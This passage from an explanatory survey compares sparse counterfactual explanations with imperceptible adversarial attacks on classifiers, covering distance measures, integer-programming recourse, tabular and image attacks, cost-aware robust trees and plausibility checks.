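But minimising L1 distance does not guarantee changing the fewest features. Suppose a tree ensemble would approve an applicant if feature A rose by 5, or if features B and C each rose by 2. The second change has a smaller L1 distance, 4 instead of 5, but alters two features instead of one. Keane and Smyth cite tests in which many counterfactuals found with the scaled L1 distance changed more than four features. Vidal and Ferry similarly argue that an L1 penalty in training gives only weak, indirect control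 over how many features a model uses.

### A cap or a weight

The earlier linear example counted changes exactly, with a 0-1 variable zⱼ for each feature and a big-M constraint. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, do the same but cap the count at K, with M as the large constant:

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ M zⱼ for every feature j, and Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ K.

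Maragno and colleagues also describe an alternative without a cap, which adds a penalty of α Σⱼ zⱼ to the distance, or α for each changed feature.

The alternative is simpler, but it doesn't guarantee at most K changes, and there can be some numbers of changes that it never returns, whatever the value of α. For an invented model, the table gives the smallest distance that flips the decision with one, two or three changes, and the total to minimise for three values of α.

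| Features changed | Smallest distance | Total, α = 2 | Total, α = 3 | Total, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

The solver returns three changes when α is below 3.5 and one when α is above it. No value of α gives the answer with two changes, but a cap of K = 2 does. A cap can also leave the problem with no solution, which proves that K changes are not enough.

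### Costs and lists of alternatives

Ustun and colleagues replace distance with an estimate of how hard each change would be. They wanted to find out whether people rejected by a linear classifier have recourse, and what they could do. Their integer programme gives each feature j a list of possible steps aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂ and so on, each with a cost cⱼₖ calculated in advance. The variable vⱼₖ is 1 if the person takes step k, and uⱼ is 1 if the feature stays as it is. With weights wⱼ and a shortfall of s, the problem is to

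minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ

subject to Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ ≥ s, and uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1 for every feature j.

Features the person can't change have no steps. Calculating the penalties for steps in advance keeps the objective linear, however those penalties vary, as in Kantchelian and colleagues' tree encoding.

The applicant from the first section, with an income of £30,000 and two open loans, is 15 points short of approval. Leaving pets aside, suppose her possible steps have these costs:

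| Step | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £5,000 more | 5 | 1 |
| Earn £10,000 more | 10 | 2.5 |
| Earn £15,000 more | 15 | 5 |
| Pay off one loan | 10 | 2 |
| Pay off both loans | 20 | 6 |

The cheapest solution is to earn £5,000 more and pay off one loan, at a cost of 3. To find an alternative, Ustun and colleagues add a constraint that excludes this combination of features:

(1 − u₁) + (1 − u₂) ≤ 1,

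where feature 1 is income and feature 2 is loans. The next solution is to earn £15,000 more, at a cost of 5. After excluding changes to income alone, the solver returns paying off both loans, at a cost of 6. It then proves that no other combination works. The cheapest of the three solutions is also the least sparse.

Ustun and colleagues call such a list a flipset. They produced one for a person whom a credit-card model had rejected. She could raise her latest payment from $0 to $790, or have a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one. She could also combine a payment of $515 with two zero-balance months. Another option was to pay $775 and have one fewer month of low spending, but few people would consider a $15 reduction in the payment worth a second change.

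For these lists, the cost of a change depends on how many people are above the person. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people above her, while moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it by only a tenth. The cost is based on the logarithm of the old share divided by the new one, which is 0.69 for the first move and 0.11 for the second.

The solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find the easiest action or prove that none existed. Ustun and colleagues could therefore check a whole population for recourse, and they found that a sparse model can harm the people it is used to assess. In data on 30,000 credit-card customers, a stronger penalty on the model's weights left the model with fewer features that people could change. Some customers lost all recourse, mainly because the model used a record of whether they had ever defaulted. The penalty hardly affected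 the model's accuracy.

### Making the alternatives different

Russell also uses an integer programme for linear classifiers, minimising the scaled L1 distance. Each feature can take either an ordinary number or a special code. In a credit file, for example, a feature may contain the number of months since the last missed payment or a code for "no record". The programme uses a 0-1 variable for each code and another for the ordinary range to ensure that each feature takes either one code or an ordinary number.

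To get a different counterfactual, Russell forbids the changes that the previous one made. If it gave a feature a new numerical value, the solver can no longer alter that number, though it can still switch the feature to one of its codes. If it switched the feature to a code, the solver cannot use that code again. He adds these restrictions one at a time, drops any that would leave no solution, and stops when an answer repeats. For the law student, this gives three counterfactuals that each change one feature: a lower exam score, a lower grade average and a different race. The third reveals the model's racial bias.

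Ustun and colleagues' procedure excludes only an exact combination of features, so the same feature can appear in most of their alternatives. Russell's restrictions force more variety, but the later counterfactuals can become unwieldy. For one applicant in a home-loan dataset, the nine counterfactuals changed 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 4, 4, 6 and 11 features, in order of increasing distance. Maragno and colleagues suggest using the solutions that the solver finds on its way to the best one as alternatives. This takes no extra searches, but it gives no control over how different the solutions are.

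### Changes that cause other changes

Both programmes treat the changes in an action as separate tasks. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) takes into account that one change can cause another. Its solver uses a matrix of the effects that features have on each other to choose the changes and their order together. The method works for linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks.

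An explanation that changes more features can take less effort to follow, because changing one feature can change another. Suppose that a person needs one more level of job skill and £6,000 more income to get a loan, and that the extra skill would raise her income by that amount. If she improves her skill first, she has nothing more to do. If she starts with the income, she has to find the £6,000 some other way. In one of Kanamori and colleagues' examples, the ordered action changed more features than the unordered one, but they expected that the person would only have to carry out the first step, improving her job skill.

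### One large change or several small ones

Only the fifth of Russell's nine counterfactuals for the home-loan applicant changes a single feature. It raises the average age of the accounts on his credit file from 78 to 298 months. If he opened and closed no accounts, he would have to wait more than 18 years. A solver that minimised only the number of changed features would return this answer, or another with one change, rather than any of those with two or three.

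The number of features changed and the size of the changes are separate measures. In an experiment on flight data in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), the median number of changed features was five in three of the four set-ups and three in the other. The counterfactuals often changed the departure delay, and changed it by more than they changed any other feature, but the count does not reflect the size of that change.

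Researchers who favour sparsity can answer this objection by constraining the number of changed features and minimising the cost of the changes. For example, a solver can look for the easiest action that changes at most three features. This answers the objection if the costs are realistic. By default, Ustun and colleagues assume that equal shifts in percentile are equally hard for every feature, but they let an expert adjust the costs.

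### Changes that describe nobody

When features are correlated, changing only one of them can produce a person unlike anyone in the data. Working with German credit data, Maragno and colleagues penalised the number of changes and excluded impossible ones. One of the resulting counterfactuals changed only the applicant's age, which they considered unrealistic because everything else stayed the same. Constraints that keep x′ close to real data can prevent this, but they make the explanation less sparse. On home-loan data, these constraints lowered the average sparsity score from 0.94 to 0.75, where 1 is best.

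Keane and Smyth looked for sparse counterfactuals among real cases by comparing cases on opposite sides of a decision in 20 datasets and counting the features that differed. In nearly all the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features, and treating small numerical differences as equal hardly raised that share. This measure may be too pessimistic, because each case needs only one suitable partner. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs amounts to about 60 partners per case on average, although some cases may have none.

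How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and that errors in different features can reasonably be treated as independent. Russell's home-loan data include an applicant whom the model would have approved if an external risk estimate had been 72 instead of missing. She needs to know about this one gap in her file, whether or not anyone else has the same combination of values. If she wanted advice on what to do over the next few years, an unrealistic combination would be much less useful.

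### Several equally short answers

Several answers can tie for the fewest changed features but change different ones, as with the law student and the earlier linear example. Minimising the count doesn't determine which to choose. Distance can break the tie, but the explanation then depends on how someone scaled the features. A bank could also exploit the choice by reporting a low income instead of a feature it would rather not discuss.

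Showing several answers reduces this problem. In Russell's test, two very similar applicants got similar lists, which suggests that a full list may be less arbitrary than a single answer. Ustun and colleagues add that a full list can help someone challenge the model, for instance if 15 of the 16 ways to change a decision are legally contestable. But Russell admits that a full list can be overwhelming, and it loses some of the brevity that sparsity was meant to provide.

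*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a more compact alternative, called a necessary reason. This is a combination of the person's current feature values such that, if the person no longer had those values, the decision would change whatever the new values were. One necessary reason can replace a long list of examples, but some decisions have none.

Even a short, well-chosen explanation relies on the unstated assumption that every feature it does not mention stays the same. Ustun and colleagues warn that a person may follow the advice and still be rejected because she has changed another feature in the meantime, for example by taking out a new loan. They suggest also listing the features that must not change, or recommending slightly larger changes as a buffer.

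## What makes an attack imperceptible, and when does that matter?

A change is imperceptible if the relevant observer does not notice it, which is usually what an attacker hopes for. On an image, a slight change to every pixel can be much harder to notice than a large change to one. But people have to read a counterfactual explanation, so it helps if the list of changes is short.

The table compares two invented changes to a digit image with 784 pixels, whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

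| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel becomes 0.9 lighter | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.03 | 784 | 23.5 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

A shift of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Few people would see it, whereas a white dot on a black background stands out. Yet the dot is by far the smaller change under L0 and L1, and the two are about equal under L2. The shift is much smaller only under L∞. Researchers therefore usually measure attacks on images with L∞ or L2.

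A small budget is also meant to keep the true label the same. If the altered image showed a different digit, the model's new answer might be correct, and the change would not be an attack. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) points out that attacks and defences both commonly assume that a small enough distance guarantees similarity.

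### L∞ in a mixed-integer problem

As in Kantchelian and colleagues' tree encoding, one extra continuous variable, b, can stand for the largest single change:

minimise b, subject to −b ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ b for every feature j,

together with the constraints that describe the model and the wanted class. For a digit image, measuring the distance this way takes one variable and 1,568 inequalities, whereas L0 needs a 0-1 variable for every pixel. If the budget ε is fixed in advance, even b is unnecessary, because the solver can simply restrict each x′ⱼ to the range from xⱼ − ε to xⱼ + ε.

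Minimising L∞ can also produce changes that serve no purpose. Suppose the earlier linear classifier, whose smallest change under L∞ was 1.0, had a fifth feature with a weight of zero. The solver could move this feature by up to 1.0 without worsening the objective or affecting the score. Such a change might not matter in an attack on an image, but it would be misleading in an explanation. A second run can remove it by fixing b at its minimum and minimising the number of changed features.

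### Do people overlook small distances?

People can overlook changes that are large under all the usual distances. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from other researchers, in which a model misclassified photographs of a dog and a horse after a slight rotation and shift. The altered photographs look much like the originals, but in each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A defence against small L∞ changes does not protect against attacks like these.

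Sharif and colleagues tested whether small distances guarantee similarity by asking 399 people to label 25 images each. One group saw original images, another saw images altered to fool a model, and a third saw images altered by a similar distance to fool people as well. For L0, a member of the team edited the digits by hand. The table gives the share of answers that matched the true label.

| Distance | Images | Size of change | Original | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
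|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | digits | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | small photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | small photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The results in the last column contradict the assumption that these distances preserve the true label. Someone can see stray specks around a 7 and still read it as a 7, so the second-to-last column doesn't show that people failed to notice the changes. Sharif and colleagues also stress that published attacks may well be imperceptible, since other things besides the distance limit shape them. A lower limit might guarantee similarity, but it might also leave the attacker with no successful change.

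Researchers had rarely checked the assumption that pixel distances match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used distances between pixels. A fifth of those assumed without evidence that the distances matched human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. After testing people on small changes to images, the study advised against pixel distances and several possible replacements, including structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also found pixel distances unsuitable in an experiment with human observers, but described established measures of image quality as a solid alternative.

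Sharif and colleagues' examples support the more cautious view of structural similarity. On this measure, which has a maximum of 1, two portraits with different people's faces scored 0.95, but the photograph of the horse and its slightly transformed copy scored only 0.36. It may be impossible to capture perception in a single number. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that whether people notice a difference also depends on how much time they have to look and whether they have a reason to search for one.

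Some attacks on images change few pixels without hiding the change. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) cites attacks that confine visible noise to a small patch of the image. Others have fooled road-sign classifiers with stickers on a stop sign. The stickers may count as a small change under L0, but Gilmer and colleagues call the altered signs far from subtle. They add that anyone who wanted to cause a crash could more easily knock the sign over, and that self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway.

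### Changes to a table

Almost anyone can check what an image shows, but judging a loan application or a medical record takes expertise. Ballet and colleagues consider a bank customer who enters false information to get a loan. They assume an expert examines some entries, such as income, more closely than others. Their measure of perceptibility therefore multiplies the change in each feature by a weight vⱼ and takes an ordinary norm of the result. The weight represents how likely the expert is to check that feature.

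In the loan model from the first section, the applicant was 15 points short. Suppose we measure perceptibility with a weighted L1, where the weights are 1 for each £1,000 of income, 5 for each open loan and 0.2 for each pet. Claiming £15,000 more income then scores 15, claiming £5,000 more income and one fewer loan scores 10, and claiming two pets scores only 0.4. The least perceptible lie uses a feature that affects the model's decision but no loan officer would think to check.

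Ballet and colleagues had no experts to supply the weights, so they weighted each feature by the strength of its correlation with the outcome. They compared their method, LowProFool, with DeepFool on neural networks trained on four credit datasets. DeepFool minimises the ordinary L2 distance. The table gives the average size of successful changes.

| Dataset | L2, DeepFool | L2, LowProFool | Weighted L2, DeepFool | Weighted L2, LowProFool |
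|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.210 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Credit-card default | 0.023 | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Australian credit | 0.500 | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.210 |
| Lending Club | 0.107 | 0.124 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

LowProFool made larger changes than DeepFool, but to features with low weights. This was expected, because only LowProFool was designed to minimise the weighted distance. It also failed on 3% to 14% of the inputs, while DeepFool almost always succeeded. The more informative result is that altering features with little connection to the outcome could still change the networks' decisions. It is unknown whether a real loan officer would have missed the changes.

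*Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) argues against the view that attackers should change only the less important features. It also argues that, for most tabular datasets, only an expert in the subject could judge whether a change was imperceptible. For phishing websites it uses a simpler test, under which a change to the source code is imperceptible if the page looks the same.

### Several measures instead of one

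*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) proposes seven properties of an imperceptible change. The change should be small, affect few features, and stay close to the distribution of the data. It should mostly avoid features that normally vary little, and leave fixed features such as sex unchanged. It should also produce only possible values and respect the dependencies between features.

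These aims can conflict. He and colleagues measure closeness to the data with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03, while raising only one gives 2.29. The sparser change looks more unusual because the two features usually rise and fall together.

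He and colleagues tested five attacks on five datasets, and the altered records were often easy to spot. On purely numerical data, the attacks changed nearly every feature, on average at least 7.4 of 8 in diabetes records and 29.8 of 30 in breast cancer records. (These figures leave out one combination of attack and model that rarely succeeded.) In one record from the COMPAS data on reoffending, DeepFool lowered a man's age from 80 to 18 and raised his prior offences from 0 to 38, but left his age category at "Greater than 45". In a diabetes record, two attacks raised the body mass index from around 30 to about 60 or more.

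DeepFool also changed race in 10% of the records in an income dataset, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%. He et al. consider this a drawback, partly on ethical grounds. But a change can be ethically objectionable without being noticeable, and a false entry may well go undetected if nobody checks it.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 11 datasets and measured the outlier rate, which is the share of altered records whose Mahalanobis distance exceeded a statistical threshold. The table gives the range of outlier rates across four models for the three datasets that mix numbers and categories. The Carlini-Wagner attack is the L2 version.

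| Dataset | Three L∞ attacks | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity prices | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

The high rates may come from the attacks' fixed budget rather than from L∞ itself. The three L∞ attacks could change each feature by up to 0.3, or 30% of its range, and such attacks tend to use the whole budget, while DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack search for the smallest change. A solver that minimised L∞ could return changes much smaller than the budget allows. Carlini and Wagner's low rates are also less impressive than they look, because their attack often failed and in some tests changed no features.

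*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) goes further and uses a generative model to keep the altered record within the distribution of the data. This suits cases where the observer never sees the original record. A loan officer, for example, usually knows only what the applicant has written, so unless she asks for a payslip, she can judge whether the application looks credible but not how far it is from the truth.

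### What real attackers need to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. The table lists their main types of attacker, from most to least restricted.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given original | none found |
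| The content of a given original | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| An ordinary appearance | a disguise that must get past both a camera and a guard |
| A message or function | spam that still advertises, malware that still works |
| Nothing | a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone |

An attacker who can't make an imperceptible change may still succeed with a visible one. People who watch an illegal stream, for example, don't mind odd cropping as long as they can follow the match. A spammer can write a new email from scratch, so there may be no original input from which to measure a distance. Gilmer and colleagues accept, though, that a less noticeable attack can be useful, for instance because it works for longer before anyone discovers it.

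Linear constraints can express many of the conditions that these attackers face. For example, a malware detector may use the list of code libraries that a program imports as features. An attacker can easily add an unused library, but removing a necessary one can break the program. The constraint x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ therefore lets the attacker add an import but not remove one.

Dependencies between features work in a similar way. Let a be a person's age in whole years, and let the 0-1 variables u, m and o stand for the categories "under 25", "25 to 45" and "over 45". If ages run from 18 to 100, the constraints are

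u + m + o = 1 and 18u + 25m + 46o ≤ a ≤ 24u + 45m + 100o.

When o is 1, the age must be between 46 and 100, so the solver can't return an 18-year-old in the category "over 45". Changing the age from 80 to 18 now alters three columns (a, u and o) but misstates only one fact, so a solver that minimises the number of changes should count it once.

Other dependencies are harder to express. If one feature is the share of a user's posts that contain a link and another is the total number of posts, the number of posts with links is the product of the two, which is not linear. Some dependencies also require knowledge that the data don't contain. In their 2024 tests, He and colleagues left out two attacks that respect dependencies, one because its code was not public and the other because it needed expert knowledge that their datasets lacked. Their results therefore describe attacks that ignore dependencies,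 and don't show how noticeable one that respects them would be.

### Attackers with a budget

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, replace distance with the attacker's costs. The usual distances treat an increase and a decrease alike, but in practice one direction can be much more expensive. For a spammer on Twitter, posting fewer messages costs almost nothing, while posting many more attracts attention. To include both directions in a mixed-integer problem, let pⱼ be the increase in feature j and qⱼ the decrease, with unit costs cⱼ and kⱼ:

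minimise Σⱼ (cⱼpⱼ + kⱼqⱼ), subject to x′ⱼ = xⱼ + pⱼ − qⱼ and pⱼ, qⱼ ≥ 0.

If every change has a positive weight in the objective, the solver never increases and decreases the same feature at once, because reducing both pⱼ and qⱼ by the same amount would lower the objective and leave x′ⱼ unchanged.

Chen and colleagues used such costs to train tree ensembles that are more costly to evade. They sorted changes to 25 features of Twitter links into four categories, with negligible, low, medium or high cost, and gave the attacker a smaller range for higher-cost changes. Tree training normally chooses the test that best separates harmful examples from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can move any example within range across the tested value, and choose the test that best separates the examples under that attack. In their illustration with six examples, the ordinary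 test classifies all six correctly without an attack but only four under attack. The robust test classifies five correctly with or without the attack.

They then used Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer encoding to find the lowest-cost successful evasion. The costs in the table count each unit of change as 1 in the negligible category, 2 in the low category and 4 in the medium category, and the attacker cannot make high-cost changes. All features range from 0 to 1. The comparison with L∞ uses an earlier method for robust trees.

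| Training | Accuracy | Harmless messages flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| L∞, budget 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| L∞, budget 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, four ranges | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, medium and high merged | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

Evasion cost 10.6 times as much against the model with four ranges as against the ordinary model. L∞ training with a large budget raised the cost further, but the resulting model flagged 12% of harmless messages. The cost-aware models achieved most of this protection with far fewer false alarms. Even so, the model with four ranges would have flagged about 2,900 of the 71,070 harmless test messages, compared with about 630 for the ordinary model.

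The cost-aware models were also much larger than the ordinary one, with 150 trees instead of 30, so the costs may not explain the whole improvement. The costs are also the researchers' own estimates, not market prices. But the protection extended beyond the costs used in training, as the models also became harder to evade under L1 and L2. Kantchelian and colleagues' trees, hardened under L0, had become easier to evade under other distances.

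### When an attacker wants few changes

Sparsity can also help an attacker. For example, each word a spammer alters can make the message less effective at selling. Gilmer and colleagues accept as realistic the limit on the number of changes used in earlier work on spam. Similarly, each false entry on a loan application is another one that the bank might check.

A simple model connects this to the expert's attention. Suppose that a loan officer detects a false entry in feature j with probability rⱼ, independently of the others and regardless of its size. Let zⱼ be 1 if the applicant falsifies that feature. The chance that the officer detects nothing is the product of (1 − rⱼ) over all falsified features. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the least noticeable set of changes is the one that minimises

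Σⱼ −log(1 − rⱼ) zⱼ.

If all entries are equally likely to be checked, this minimises the number of changes. But suppose the officer would detect a false income 50% of the time and a false entry in each of three minor features 10% of the time. False entries in all three minor features would then go unnoticed in 73% of cases, compared with 50% for the single change to income.

An explanation should favour changes to the entries that the officer pays attention to. If changing either her income or three obscure entries would reverse the decision, the bank should tell the applicant about her income, because she understands it and has reason to care about it. An attacker has reason to avoid changing income because the bank cares about it too. Sparsity and imperceptibility therefore differ in whether someone is meant to read the change or overlook it. When only a program examines the input, as with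 much malware, there may be nobody to notice the change. The attacker then looks for the easiest change that works, as Ustun and colleagues' integer programme does for a rejected applicant.

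## Is the smallest change a realistic one?

A solver that minimises only the distance may return an input that could never occur. For example, it might find that a bank would have approved a 25-year-old if she had spent 30 years in her current job. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles inputs that occur in the data, and actionable if the person concerned could make the changes.

Khouna and colleagues measured how often the nearest counterfactuals for random forests are plausible. They scored each counterfactual with an isolation forest, a set of randomly built trees that detects unusual inputs. They trained it on examples of the wanted class and set the threshold so that 10% of those examples would fail. Between 18% and 96% of the counterfactuals passed, depending on the dataset. When the researchers added passing the test as a constraint on the search, every counterfactual passed,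 but the searches took longer. The table gives median search times in seconds.

| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint | Constraint programming, without / with | OCEAN, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 96% | 4.6 / 10.9 | 10.3 / 27.0 |
| Students | 90% | 1.4 / 9.5 | 5.8 / 25.8 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 82% | 2.0 / 17.8 | 12.0 / 48.4 |
| Online news | 82% | 6.3 / 21.6 | 41.9 / 132.5 |
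| Phishing | 80% | 2.1 / 9.3 | 6.8 / 28.0 |
| Credit cards | 70% | 3.1 / 12.9 | 15.7 / 39.9 |
| German credit | 68% | 3.4 / 12.2 | 13.9 / 50.7 |
| Spam emails | 50% | 11.6 / 43.4 | 61.9 / 106.7 |
| Breast cancer | 22% | 1.9 / 16.5 | 7.2 / 38.0 |
| Seeds | 18% | 1.6 / 18.5 | 20.2 / 78.5 |

The second column gives the shares for constraint programming; OCEAN's differ by at most four percentage points. The shares depend heavily on the set-up. Khouna and colleagues found that 70% of answers were plausible on the credit-card data and 50% on the spam data, whereas Parmentier and Vidal had found 0% and 100% in 2021. The earlier study looked for changes towards only one of the two classes, used 20 inputs per dataset, and calculated the plausibility score slightly differently.

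### Do attacks and explanations find the same inputs?

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared two counterfactual methods with three attacks. They compared the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues with DeepFool and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The other counterfactual method, C-CHVAE, uses a generative model that turns each input into a short code and can turn codes back into inputs. It searches among codes close to that of the original input, so its results tend to resemble real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared it with NAE, an attack that also searches among the codes of a generative model.

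For the gradient methods, they assumed that the score is linear near x. Let w be its weights, m the shortfall, and λ the weight on the squared L2 distance. Wachter and colleagues' method then changes the input by

δ = m w / (‖w‖² + λ),

while DeepFool changes it by m w / ‖w‖². Both changes point straight at the decision boundary and differ only in length. Carlini and Wagner's attack moves in the same direction, by c·w in the paper's approximation, so it matches DeepFool when c = m / ‖w‖².

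Pawelczyk and colleagues proved upper bounds on the distance between the attacks' results and the counterfactual, and these bounds shrink as x gets closer to the boundary. In the earlier linear example, where m is 1.2 and ‖w‖² is 0.5, Wachter and colleagues' method with λ = 0.1 raises feature 1 by 1.2, while DeepFool raises it by 1.44. The L2 distance between the two results is 0.28. Pawelczyk and colleagues say the methods agree exactly when λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), which would be −1 in this example. By their formula for δ, however, the methods agree only as λ approaches zero.

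C-CHVAE and NAE solve the same problem if they share a generative model and can change every feature. Their results may still differ because both sample codes at random. If they succeed at distances r₁ and r₂ from the original code, the two new codes are at most r₁ + r₂ apart. If the generative model stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the resulting inputs are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart. This bound is weak evidence that the inputs are similar, since it holds even if the two codes are on opposite sides of the original.

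The experiments, which used data on income, reoffending and German credit, provide better evidence. None of the results broke the bounds. The researchers also ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and measured how well the rankings agreed using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the average correlations for neural networks.

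| Counterfactual method | Attack | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Wachter and colleagues | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wachter and colleagues | NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini and Wagner | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Whether a method used a generative model mattered more than whether it was meant for attacks or explanations. However, the researchers let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including age and race. With realistic limits on what a person can change, the attacks and counterfactuals would probably have been less alike.

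### Counterfactuals far from any real example

A model assigns a class to every possible input, even in regions where it had no training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without leaving the wanted class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a separate region that the model assigns to that class but that contains no such example.

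To look for pockets, they took each test input and found the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They sampled many points within that distance and checked which of those in the other class were unjustified, meaning not connected to a training example. Between 29% and 81% of test inputs had at least one unjustified point nearby. The share was highest for a random forest trained on reoffending data, where on average 27% of the sampled points in the other class were unjustified. On Boston house-price data, the share was 63% for a random forest and 29% for a support vector machine. A logistic regression model has no such pockets, because each of its classes is a single connected region.

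Laugel and colleagues then tested three counterfactual methods on inputs with many unjustified points nearby. Depending on the method and dataset, 63% to 100% of the counterfactuals were justified. None of these methods was an exact solver, which would return a point in a pocket, however small, whenever the pocket is closer than the main region of the class. These results may therefore understate the risk for exact methods.

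### Why the nearest image of another class looks like noise

Turning a handwritten 9 into a convincing 7 means erasing one stroke and perhaps moving another, which changes many pixels a lot. A much smaller change is usually enough to change a classifier's output, because the effects of small changes to hundreds of pixels add up. Under L2, the smallest input change that shifts a linear score by a given amount is proportional to the weights, and in a neural network the gradient plays the role of the weights near x. For an ordinary image classifier, the resulting change looks like noise. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) show an example in which such a classifier becomes very confident in the new class although no feature of that class has appeared.

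Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, stops many of these small changes from altering the decision. A change that still alters it usually has to be larger and tends to add recognisable features of the new class. Augustin and colleagues measured the effect on small colour photographs, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Their method, RATIO, also trains the classifier to be unsure about unrelated images.

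| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 70.4% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% |

The choice of distance still matters for a robust classifier. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* that L2 altered the background of larger photographs, while L1 produced single pixels in unnatural colours. They proposed L1.5 as a compromise and asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 images.

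| Judged to be | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Showing meaningful features of the new class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

Even with L1.5, participants found fewer than four in ten images realistic. The changes were also not the smallest that worked, because the method makes the classifier as confident as possible within a fixed limit on their size. The images were still useful for finding faults, such as the classifier's association of watermarks with Granny Smith apples, which came from a bias in the training images.

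Robust training improves the explanation by changing the model, so a hospital that wants to explain a classifier it already uses would have to replace that classifier. The alternative is to leave the classifier alone and use a generative model to keep the altered images realistic. Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, trace this approach to DiME, which adds noise to the original image and removes it step by step while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the wanted class. Another method, ACE, starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the attack's changes more meaningful.

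FiRe keeps the noise at one level instead of removing it gradually. It repeatedly adjusts the noisy image, predicts a clean version in a single step, and passes that version to the classifier. It limits changes to the regions that affect the classifier's score most, and stops once the target class is probable enough. On photographs of faces and chest X-rays, Zeng and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of earlier methods. FiRe was about three times as fast as the strongest recent method and produced 1,000 counterfactuals in just over six minutes.

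Many diffusion methods rely on a classifier that works on noisy images, and ordinary classifiers may not work well on them. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building the classifier into the diffusion model. A user can then switch recognisable concepts on or off. On photographs of faces, this method changed the decision at least as often as earlier methods, and the changed images stayed closer to the originals. But it explains the built-in classifier, so it doesn't help the hospital explain the one it already has. None of these image methods proves that its change is the smallest.

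### Plausibility as a constraint

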